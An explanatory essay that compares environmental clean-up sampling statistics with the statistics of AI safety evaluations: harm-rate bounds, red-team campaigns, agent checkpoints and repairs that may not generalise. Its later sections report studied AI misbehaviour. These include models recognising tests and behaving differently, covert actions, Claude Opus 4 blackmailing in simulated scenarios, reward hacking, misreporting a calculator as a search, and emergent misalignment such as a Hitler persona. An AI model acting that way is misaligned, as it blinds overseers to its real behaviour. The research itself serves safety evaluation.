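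Treating "less than" results as zeros can make a site pass when it would otherwise fail. Suppose the limit is 5, and five of eight samples come back as "less than 4" while the others measure 5.5, 6 and 6. If the analyst enters the five as zeros, the average is 2.2 and its upper confidence limit is 4.2, so the site passes even under a test that presumes it is contaminated. If she enters them as 4, the average is 4.7 and the upper confidence limit is 5.3, so the site fails that test.

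Entering half the detection limit, a common compromise, is also a guess. EPA notes that when a large share of the measurements are below the detection limit, the average is not useful and the median works better. The Sign test needs no invented values here, because a reading below 4 is also below 5. Only five of the eight samples are below 5, so the site fails.

Radiation laboratories can often avoid the problem by reporting the value they actually measured, with its uncertainty. After they subtract the natural background, some of these values will be negative. A negative amount of radioactive material is impossible, but an analyst who deletes the negative values or sets them to zero makes the average too high. If she keeps them, random errors in both directions tend to cancel.

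### Groundwater, one well at a time

Groundwater moves, and contaminants can return after a clean-up appears to have worked. EPA's *Recommended Approach for Evaluating Completion of Groundwater Restoration Remedial Actions* (2014) therefore calls for evidence that the water has met the clean-up levels and will continue to meet them. EPA's regional offices assess each contaminant in each monitoring well separately; an average across all the wells could hide a contaminated one.

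Judging each well separately is safer, but it makes a clean-up harder to finish. If each of 20 clean wells has a 90 percent chance of passing, the chance that all 20 pass on the first attempt is about 12 percent. Separate judgments also don't show whether the water between the wells is contaminated. To find out, investigators need to know how the water flows.

EPA divides monitoring into two phases. During remediation monitoring, treatment is still under way, and samples show whether the well has reached its clean-up level. Attainment monitoring follows, and its samples should show whether the well continues to meet that level once treatment no longer affects it.

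EPA recommends at least eight samples from each well for the attainment phase. Analysts compare the upper confidence limit on the average, normally at 95 percent confidence, with the clean-up level. This amounts to presuming that the well is contaminated. If the eight samples in the earlier example had come from a well with a clean-up level of 5, the well would have failed despite its average of 4.

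FRTR, a roundtable of federal agencies that work on clean-up technology, notes that the guidance is not a specific requirement at most sites, although owners can use it to negotiate closure. Federal rules for some hazardous-waste sites use a three-year sampling period, but regulators and owners may agree on a different one.

### Why levels rebound

One common way to clean groundwater is to pump it out and treat it. Pumping draws clean water through the sand and gravel, so samples from a well soon improve. Contaminants that have soaked into nearby clay come out much more slowly. They continue to seep into the water after the pumps stop, and their concentration can rise again, which is called rebound. Samples taken while the pumps are running cannot rule out rebound, however many there are.

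A low average cannot rule it out either. Suppose that quarterly samples after the pumps stop read:

1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5

The samples average 2.75, with an upper limit of 3.6, both below the clean-up level of 5. But the samples are rising, and if the rise continues, the tenth will exceed that level. Analysts therefore also fit a trend line to the samples, and only conclude that a well will stay clean if the line is flat or falling.

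Real measurements are noisier, and a slow rise is easy to miss. If the level rises by 0.2 each quarter and samples vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 1, a standard trend test on eight quarterly samples would miss the rise about 70 percent of the time. A well averaging 3.5 over those two years would exceed 5 less than a year and a half after the last sample.

The usual trend test presumes that the level in a well is not rising until the data show that it is, whereas the check on the average presumes that the level is too high until the data show otherwise. Too few samples therefore make it harder to pass the check on the average but easier to pass the trend test. A cautious regulator could instead ask the owner to show that any rise is too slow to reach the clean-up level within, say, ten years. That would normally take more samples over a longer period.

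Taking samples closer together is a poor substitute for sampling over a longer period. Eight samples from one well in the same month are clustered, and they leave almost no time for a rebound in contamination to appear.

### A radium marker at Hunters Point

In 1999 EPA removed Parcel A, a hilltop section of the Hunters Point Naval Shipyard in San Francisco, from its Superfund list of the most seriously polluted sites. The US Navy transferred the land to the city's redevelopment agency in 2004, and developers later built homes there. The Navy had worked with radioactive material elsewhere in the shipyard for decades, but it had used Parcel A mostly for housing and offices. Navy records suggested that only a few buildings there might have been affected, so the land had no full radiation survey before the transfer.

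People began to doubt the Navy's clean-up after two supervisors at one of its contractors admitted falsifying records of soil sampling in other parts of the shipyard. In 2018 the California Department of Public Health scanned the accessible ground on Parcel A. That September, its staff found a deck marker buried less than a foot deep near the homes. The marker was a glowing disc containing radium, of a kind that ships' crews had used to find their way in the dark. The department removed it and concluded that residents faced no radiation hazard.

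The review of the site's history, which determined where anyone would look, missed the marker. More soil samples would probably not have helped, because a sampling grid is very unlikely to hit a disc a few centimetres across. The marker may also have been too deep for surface soil samples, which go down only 15 centimetres in one of EPA's examples. A scan on foot, the method that eventually found the marker, would have had a much better chance. One small disc would not have noticeably changed the parcel's average, so the land could have passed the Sign test with the marker still in the ground.

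## AI safety tests that record no harmful behaviour

AI developers decide in advance where to look for harmful behaviour, much as officials decided which parts of Hunters Point needed a radiation survey. They run a model on an evaluation set, a fixed collection of prompts or tasks, such as the 520 requests for harmful help in the public set AdvBench. A person or another AI model then applies a scoring rule to determine which answers count as harmful. The harm rate is the share of trials with a harmful answer. It depends on the rule as well as the model, because a stricter rule counts more borderline answers as harmful.

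### A clean result on 520 prompts

If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the 95 percent upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass the same test 59 percent of the time. Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs calculates both figures in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, using the formula behind the rule of three. The table shows how many prompts a developer would need at other rates.

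| Harm rate | Prompts needed so that a model with this rate passes less than 5 percent of the time | Prompts needed for a clean result to favour half this rate by 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The last column is for a developer who claims to have halved a harm rate, the improvement that safety reports claim most often, according to Kaur. This claim requires more prompts because the improved model might still give a harmful answer, so a clean result does less to distinguish the two rates. With 520 prompts, a clean result favours a rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by only 1.3 to 1.

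Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than about 100,000 independent trials. For any rate below about 1 in 70,000, seeing no harmful behaviour in that many trials favours half the rate over the full rate by less than 2 to 1. AI models may help with chemical or biological weapons that rarely, but nobody has good measurements. For such hazards, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging their evaluation sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

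The paper also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure, by a factor of 1.4 when the harm rate is 1 percent. This is correct but easy to misread, because a single failure is also evidence that the rate is below 1 percent, at which 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers. A clean result favours a rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent by about 14 to 1, and one failure favours it by about 7 to 1. When the comparison is between 1 in 1,000 and half that rate, one failure favours the higher rate.

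Other work on small evaluations supports the use of an upper bound. Many developers calculate error bars from the central limit theorem, with a formula that multiplies the observed rate by one minus that rate. When the observed rate is zero, the error bar has no width, which wrongly suggests that the model is certain to behave. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. For a clean result on 520 prompts, the upper ends of these two-sided intervals are 0.73 and 0.71 percent. The exact method gives 0.71 percent too. (Kaur's 0.57 percent is lower because it is a one-sided bound.)

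*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared interval methods on simulated and real evaluation data, and found that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals did best for yes-or-no results. But their upper limits differ when a test records no harmful behaviour. The Jeffreys interval uses a prior that puts more weight near zero, so its upper limit is lower, at 0.48 percent. A developer who chose between them after seeing the data could lower the reported limit by a third without testing another prompt.

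### The comparison of eight evaluation suites

Kaur applied the same calculations to eight widely used suites. The table shows four of them, with upper bounds calculated from their sizes. The last column gives the chance that a comparison of two models would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound after a clean result | Chance that a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 passes | Chance of detecting the fall |
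|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 78% | 15% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% | 19% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% | 23% |
| SafetyBench (subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% | 59% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a harmful-response rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence when no harmful responses are recorded, but none has enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding one model's rate. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would require about 3,679 prompts for each model, using a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

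These figures depend only on the number of prompts and on harm rates that Kaur assumed from published estimates, so they do not rank the suites by quality. The smallest suite, XSTest, and the largest, SafetyBench, do not measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too often. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and its 2,100-question subset excludes items with highly sensitive keywords. For these two suites, the table shows what a harm test of the same size could establish.

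### What counts as one trial

All these calculations treat prompts as independent trials, but many prompts come from the same template or paraphrase one another, and a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the rest. Suppose the 520 prompts form 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. The design effect reduces them to the equivalent of 274 independent prompts, which raises the upper bound to about 1.1 percent. Kaur considers this a rough guide and prefers to model the variation between families directly. If the families' rates of harmful behaviour follow a beta distribution, the bound is about 0.8 percent.

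Kaur asks developers to estimate the correlation from the test or state an upper limit for it. When a test records no harmful behaviour, they can only state an upper limit, as with sites where every sample is clean. Adjusting the usual error bars for clustering does not solve the problem either, because in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues the adjusted error bars still missed the true value too often when the evaluation set was small.

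A developer can also sample several answers to the same prompt. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. This puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. Users would want to know the rate per response, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The rate per response was 0.24 percent if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, and 1.2 percent if all five responses to each were harmful.

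Kaur reviewed nine public reports from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact number of trials. None of the reports gave the correlation between trials.

Testing each prompt only once can miss harm that repeated use would reveal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five small open models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test suite. When Olmo-3-7B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 0.3 percent of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 17.9 percent of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6 to 74 percent.

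With so many answers per request, even a tiny error rate in the scoring matters. A scoring model that wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63 percent of requests even if every answer were safe. The Olmo result suggests the scoring was more accurate than that, since a uniform false alarm rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have flagged more than the observed 17.9 percent of requests. If the scoring was equally accurate for Llama, false alarms cannot explain most of the 74 percent of its requests that were flagged.

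### Test prompts and real users

A clean result on AdvBench applies to prompts like those in AdvBench. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from a public collection of real chatbot conversations to see how closely the test prompts resemble everyday use. On two measures of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with one another, but only about 0.06 when compared with users' queries. AdvBench and HarmBench were also about as far from each other as from the queries, so combining them would not produce a good sample of ordinary use.

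The designers of these test suites wanted prompts that resemble attacks, which makes Kaur's comparison less damaging to the suites. The comparison does not show whether they succeeded, because no large public collection of real attackers' prompts exists. Kaur thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the existing sets. Until one exists, anyone who applies a finding of no harmful behaviour to deliberate misuse is relying on an untested assumption that the suites' prompts resemble those of real attackers.

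A developer can forecast how often a new model will give harmful answers in ordinary use by testing it on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write its own. The share of these new answers that are harmful is the forecast. Across several GPT-5 models, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

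Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and fixed those forecasts before looking at measurements from actual use. The simulation did better than OpenAI's usual challenging prompts, but overall it did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half.

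The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools responded. Running more conversations through the same simulation would not have corrected that error.

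Even an accurate simulation needs a very large sample to detect rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing it.

### Testers who adapt, and positive controls

Red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, often write each prompt in response to the model's last answer. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. To add an independent trial, someone else has to start again without anything from the earlier attempt. One failed campaign puts the upper bound on the success rate at 95 percent, while a hundred independent failed campaigns would put it at 3 percent.

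A failed campaign can still be strong evidence if such campaigns usually succeed against hazardous models and rarely succeed against acceptable ones. Let q₁ be the success rate against hazardous models and q₀ the rate against acceptable ones. A campaign that fails multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by:

(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)

If q₁ is 90 percent and q₀ is 10 percent, one failed campaign multiplies the odds by nine. A fixed evaluation set would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to favour a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by the same factor. If q₀ is 85 percent, a failed campaign multiplies the odds by about 1.06, and five provide less evidence than one does when q₀ is 10 percent. If both rates are 90 percent, a failed campaign provides no evidence. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

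To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a model that definitely has the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. Ten runs are too few, as they were for the laboratory's positive controls. Even if nine of the ten detect the capability, q₁ could still be as low as 61 percent. A campaign that found nothing in the new model would then multiply the odds that it lacks the capability by 2.3 instead of nine.

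Testers also have to estimate q₀, which is harder because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. To be cautious, Kaur uses an upper limit for q₀, which may understate the evidence from a failed campaign. If developers train the positive control to misbehave openly, it may be easier to catch than a model that developed the same behaviour by accident.

A positive control can be especially misleading if the model under test behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose campaigns succeed against the control 90 percent of the time. If a hazardous model recognises half of the campaigns and behaves well in those, while the control recognises none, they will succeed against the hazardous model only 45 percent of the time. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the hazard is absent by 1.6, but the tester believes the factor is nine.

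Adding prompts to an evaluation set may not make a clean result stronger evidence of safety. If a hazardous model has a 20 percent chance of recognising the set, and behaves well throughout when it does, it will pass at least 20 percent of the time, however many prompts the set contains. A clean result can then raise the odds that the model is acceptable at most fivefold.

Models seem to recognise many tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled almost all traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real traffic and 5.1 percent of simulated traffic. OpenAI's examples of traditional evaluations are mostly artificial coding tasks, so prompts about harmful behaviour might give different results. A model that can identify a test when asked may not behave differently during one. Still, the low rate for simulated traffic shows that it avoids many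 of the clues that identify a test, which is a good reason to include it in safety testing.

### Tasks with several stages

Some hazards arise only if an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, succeeds at a series of steps. Complete successes are rare, so testers often set up the situation at the start of each step and run the agent from there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses what testers can conclude if the agent fails every time. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails in real use.

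Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 test in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each attempted a four-stage task. Each model failed all ten unaided runs at every stage. The original testers estimated only the chance that one complete run would succeed, which they put below 1 in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1 percent. They counted each try at a single stage as one attempt and used 97.5 percent confidence.

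If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the forty failures are enough to show that the risk is below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts, or up to 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, they are enough to show this for only 10 attempts.

If the agent has the same chance of success at every stage, forty failures are compatible with a chance of up to 8.8 percent. An agent that restarts after every failure has to succeed four times in a row. At 8.8 percent per stage, the probability of that is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600, each time it starts, so it needs a great many starts before success becomes likely.

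An agent that keeps its progress after a failure needs only four successes in total. If each attempt has an 8.8 percent chance of success, the agent has about a 0.8 percent chance of finishing within 10 attempts and a 1.2 percent chance within 11. It would almost certainly finish within 169.

The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. While the risk is small, doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk for an agent that restarts, but multiplies it by about 16 for an agent that keeps its progress through four stages. Suppose a regulator wants the chance of completion to stay below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts. The tester would need about 1,200 failed test runs if the agent restarts, and about 16 million if it keeps its progress.

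Many real tasks probably fall between these extremes, because an agent can save some of its work. If it saves its progress only after the third stage, it must pass the first three in one go but can retry the last one as often as it likes. Once it reaches the last stage, it will almost certainly pass with enough attempts, so failures there provide little reassurance. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the most efficient test then devotes almost all its runs to the first three stages, in equal numbers.

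These certificates depend on the transport assumption, which is that the agent's chance of success at each stage in real use never exceeds its chance from the prepared starting point, whatever has happened before. The tests cannot check this assumption, and it could fail if an agent learns from its failures or reaches a stage in a better position than the testers prepared. The model also assumes that the agent cannot skip a stage or find another route. Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that estimates built from separate stages can understate how often an agent completes the whole task.

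A hidden cause that affects every stage can break the assumption that the stages are independent, even if the average success rates are correct. Suppose that in 5 percent of campaigns the agent has a tool that makes every stage easy, and that it always fails without the tool. If each of the forty test runs is a fresh campaign, there is a 13 percent chance that none of them includes the tool. The testers would then certify a risk below 1 percent, although the agent completes the whole task in 5 percent of campaigns.

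### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

A developer can learn more from a test that records no harmful answers by measuring how close the model came to giving one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) estimate the probability that each prompt would produce the harmful behaviour, even when it is far below 1 percent. They then fit a line to how the ten highest probabilities rise and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

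One method used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000. Of its forecasts about dangerous instructions, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the tests of this kind, it underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. To save time, most of the forecasts covered the probability of one particular harmful answer or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

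Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution, but attackers have good reason to write prompts unlike those in the test. They also tested their forecasts only on prompt sets up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation set. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation, about a thousand times larger than any they tested.

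Another approach is to make the harmful behaviour more common and then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampled its answers, and gave each harmful answer a weight. An answer that the unsafe version was 100 times more likely to produce than the original counted as one hundredth of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, a rate at which 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers.

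This method avoids the limit that Kaur calculated, because that limit applies to independent trials of the original model. But each estimate applies to one prompt, and rewording the prompt could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. The method also depends on the unsafe version producing the same kinds of harm as the original. If the unsafe version almost never produces one of those kinds, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

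Outside testers, who can usually see only a model's answers, could search for rare behaviour in steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, search near them for worse ones, and repeat. If each step keeps the worst tenth, three steps reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they measured excessively long or repetitive answers, which vary by degree. If a model either reveals a dangerous recipe or refuses, there are no intermediate results to guide the search. They also generate their prompts artificially and warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

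Developers may also want realistic examples of a rare behaviour to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing them. None of the earlier training methods it tested did better than a simple baseline, which samples from the original model until it has real examples of the behaviour and then trains a copy on them. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 answers, the baseline has to sample about 100,000 answers for each example, and a developer whose test found nothing has no examples to start with.

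## Whether AI repairs hold outside the test set

When a model shows harmful behaviour in a test, its developer can train it to stop and then repeat the test. Passing the repeated test is weaker evidence than passing a fresh one, because the developer may have kept adjusting the training until the model passed that particular test. Similarly, if a health officer finds a bacterium in one of forty wells, chlorinates that well and samples it again, the new samples tell her very little about the other thirty-nine unless she has some reason to link them to the first. Researchers therefore look for the behaviour in tests that were not used in training.

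### Training against covert actions

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They wanted to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Their repair was to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against such conduct before acting. They then tested both models in more than 180 scenarios unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

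A few serious failures remained. The training also only partly worked on a model that the researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal, and further red-teaming still found misbehaviour in it.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that when Apollo Research and OpenAI added or removed such reasoning, the rate of covert actions changed. Awareness of a test made covert actions rarer, so the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

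A rough calculation limits how much of the fall in covert action could come from the model recognising tests. It assumes that the repaired o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that recognition did not affect the original model. If the repaired model recognised half of the tests, its rate in the other half was 0.8 percent. If it recognised nine in ten, its rate in the rest was 4 percent, which is ten times the measured 0.4 percent but less than a third of the original 13 percent. Recognition could explain the whole fall only if the model recognised about 97 percent of the tests.

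### How often models recognise a test

Developers usually measure recognition by counting how often a model mentions testing in its reasoning. The count can fall even while recognition rises. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Anthropic models. When the institute asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. Over the same two models, unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. (Asking afterwards has its own weakness, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model did not have while it was working.)

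Models that recognise they are being tested do not always change their behaviour. In research that Donnelly and colleagues review, strengthening a model's internal signal of being tested changed how safely it behaved, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Another team added or removed explicit mentions of testing in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers.

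Donnelly and colleagues studied test recognition that does not appear in a model's normal output by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it classified the input as a test. The symbol appeared in 99.7 percent of answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 5.0 percent on HarmBench and 2.6 percent on StrongREJECT, two sets of harmful requests. Test recognition may therefore distort results on some test sets much more than on others. The symbol also appeared in 14.8 percent of answers to real users' conversations.

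The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity before it appeared. None of the three families of methods could do so reliably, although the researchers considered this easier than detecting recognition in an ordinary model.

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an external evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

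### Ten repairs and their unseen tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design the repairs and withheld one test per failure from the agents. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and retrained small open models for about 30 minutes at a time. The same study appears on Anthropic's research blog under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

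| Failure | What the model did | What was new in the unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's mistaken belief | New questions, with pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with a disguised harmful request | A different family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Followed an instruction hidden in the data it was processing | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Took harmful or secret actions for needless advantage | Different games from the same collection |
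| Deception | Contradicted its own beliefs under pressure | A new kind of incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Made claims that its source did not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group shape what it wrote | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information improperly | A different privacy law |
| Reward hacking | Exploited a stand-in for the real goal | Text-adventure games |
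| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it did not know | Science questions |

For each failure, the agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five tests. They knew the names of these tests but never saw the questions. Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score a repair closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 75 percent of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the tests using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. According to Anthropic's summary, the repairs closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure.

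On the unseen tests, the agents' top-ranked repair beat the original model for all ten failures. If the repairs had made no difference outside the tests used for tuning, this would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The result is good evidence that such repairs can generalise, but ten successes are compatible with up to 26 percent of similar repairs failing on an unseen test.

Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and converses with the model. An AI judge then scores the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10 (worst). They had used the unseen tests to choose which repairs to audit, so Petri was the more independent check. The chosen repairs scored better than the original models for almost every failure and conversation length.

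The prompt injection repair lowered the average Petri score from 8.7 to 2.1. The agents' best deception repair lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, although it had closed 82 percent of the gap on the tests used for tuning. A deception repair from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 in the audit, about the same as the best one. The agents' later gains on the tuning tests may therefore have done little to reduce deception outside those tests.

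The repairs also made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100 in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected a repair only if the repaired model's confidence interval lay wholly below the original's, which would normally require a drop of about 11 to 13 points. They therefore presumed that a repair had done no damage until the data showed otherwise, and they acknowledge that their check could rule out only a collapse.

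*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Chen and colleagues reduce this danger by using tests fixed in advance to decide whether a repair works. This does not help with failures that the tests don't measure, which Chen and colleagues list among the main open problems.

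In another experiment, a weaker Claude model repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The repair closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. But the agent tuned its repairs against Petri, so the 65 percent describes performance on the test used for tuning.

### Repairs tuned on a single test

The number of different tests used for tuning seems to matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one prompt-injection test to improve, the best repair closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that test. On two other prompt-injection tests, it closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and made the model slightly worse than the original on the other (−11.9 percent).

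Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment for jailbreaks with three teams of agents, each tuning on a different test. Every team substantially improved its score on its own test. When the researchers ran each team's winning repair on three tests the team had not seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some repairs raised the score simply by making the model refuse more. On two of the three tests, the repairs that Chen and colleagues rejected for excessive refusal closed at least twice as much of the gap as the ones they accepted. After the most extreme repair, the model complied with only 6 percent of harmless requests. A developer who counted only harmful answers would have ranked that repair near the top.

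### Misbehaviour that returns with familiar cues

Training a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more broadly. For example, it may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have proposed several repairs. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether those repairs still worked when questions resembled the original training data.

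| Bad training data | Repair | Misbehaviour on standard questions | With cues from the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes | Mixing in 80 percent harmless recipes | 0% | Up to 8.7% on the three questions reported |
| Insecure code | Mixing in 80 percent helpful conversation | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code | Training on 10,000 helpful answers afterwards | About 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

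All three rows are for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The cues could be innocuous. After the recipe training, none of the model's answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of the standard test's eight questions. If those 800 answers had been independent samples of everything users might ask, finding no failures would have put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.37 percent. Sampling each question 1,000 times would have lowered that bound further, but it would not have tested the model on other subjects, such as fishing trips.

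Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which a developer adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem requested, to keep the model from treating it as its normal character. Without this instruction, GPT-4.1 trained on their data called itself Hitler in 31 percent of answers when asked its name. With it, seven of ten trained models did so in at most 1 percent of answers. When the researchers brought back the training instruction, the rate rose to almost 100 percent. For some models, an instruction with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back.

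In the same experiments, training on 10,000 helpful answers left a rate of only 0.41 percent even with the cues, so that repair largely held outside the standard test as well. Inoculation was also less fragile when the training answers came from the model itself. In one such experiment with GPT-4.1, similar or opposite instructions triggered no misaligned answers. The original instruction still triggered them 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent when another model had written the training answers.

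*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that models trained on simulated agent tasks became misaligned even after the researchers filtered harmful actions out of the training data. The misalignment seems to have spread through the remaining data, but the researchers could not establish how.

### Removed knowledge and later training

Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge, such as private or dangerous information, from a finished model. *SoK* (2025), a review of this research, concludes that a common family of methods tends to suppress knowledge rather than erase it. The knowledge can reappear when someone words a question adversarially or trains the model further on harmless material, even if that material doesn't contain it.

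One likely reason repairs fail outside the test set, according to *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026), is that training changes how the model retrieves a fact without removing the fact. A paraphrased question may then still retrieve it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points to syntax as a hidden cause of such failures. If so, a tester who varies only the topic of the questions could miss them.

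A test showing that knowledge has been removed from a model applies only to the version tested. If a company certifies a model and then trains it to be better at customer service, the result no longer describes the model that people use. The risk resembles that of a disease being reintroduced to a country that had eliminated it, except that the source of the hazard may still be inside the model.

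Later training does not always undo a repair. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut in which the effects of safety training on AI agents persisted after further training to make them more helpful. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their ten repairs would persist through extensive later training on other tasks.

### Teaching the reasons behind a behaviour

In a test using simulated scenarios, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test. But the company also says that training directly on situations like those in the test can suppress the behaviour without generalising well to other situations.

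There is some evidence that Anthropic's repair worked beyond the test. The company reports continuing improvements in other behaviours on its automated assessments. To study why some training generalises, it also ran a toy experiment in which two models were trained on identical examples of preferences about cheese, after each was given a different explanation of the values behind them. The models then applied different values to subjects such as art and transport, in line with the explanations. The examples were compatible with either set of values, and the explanation determined which one each model learned. Four repetitions of the training make a chance result less likely, but an experiment about cheese is weak evidence that a repair for blackmail will generalise.

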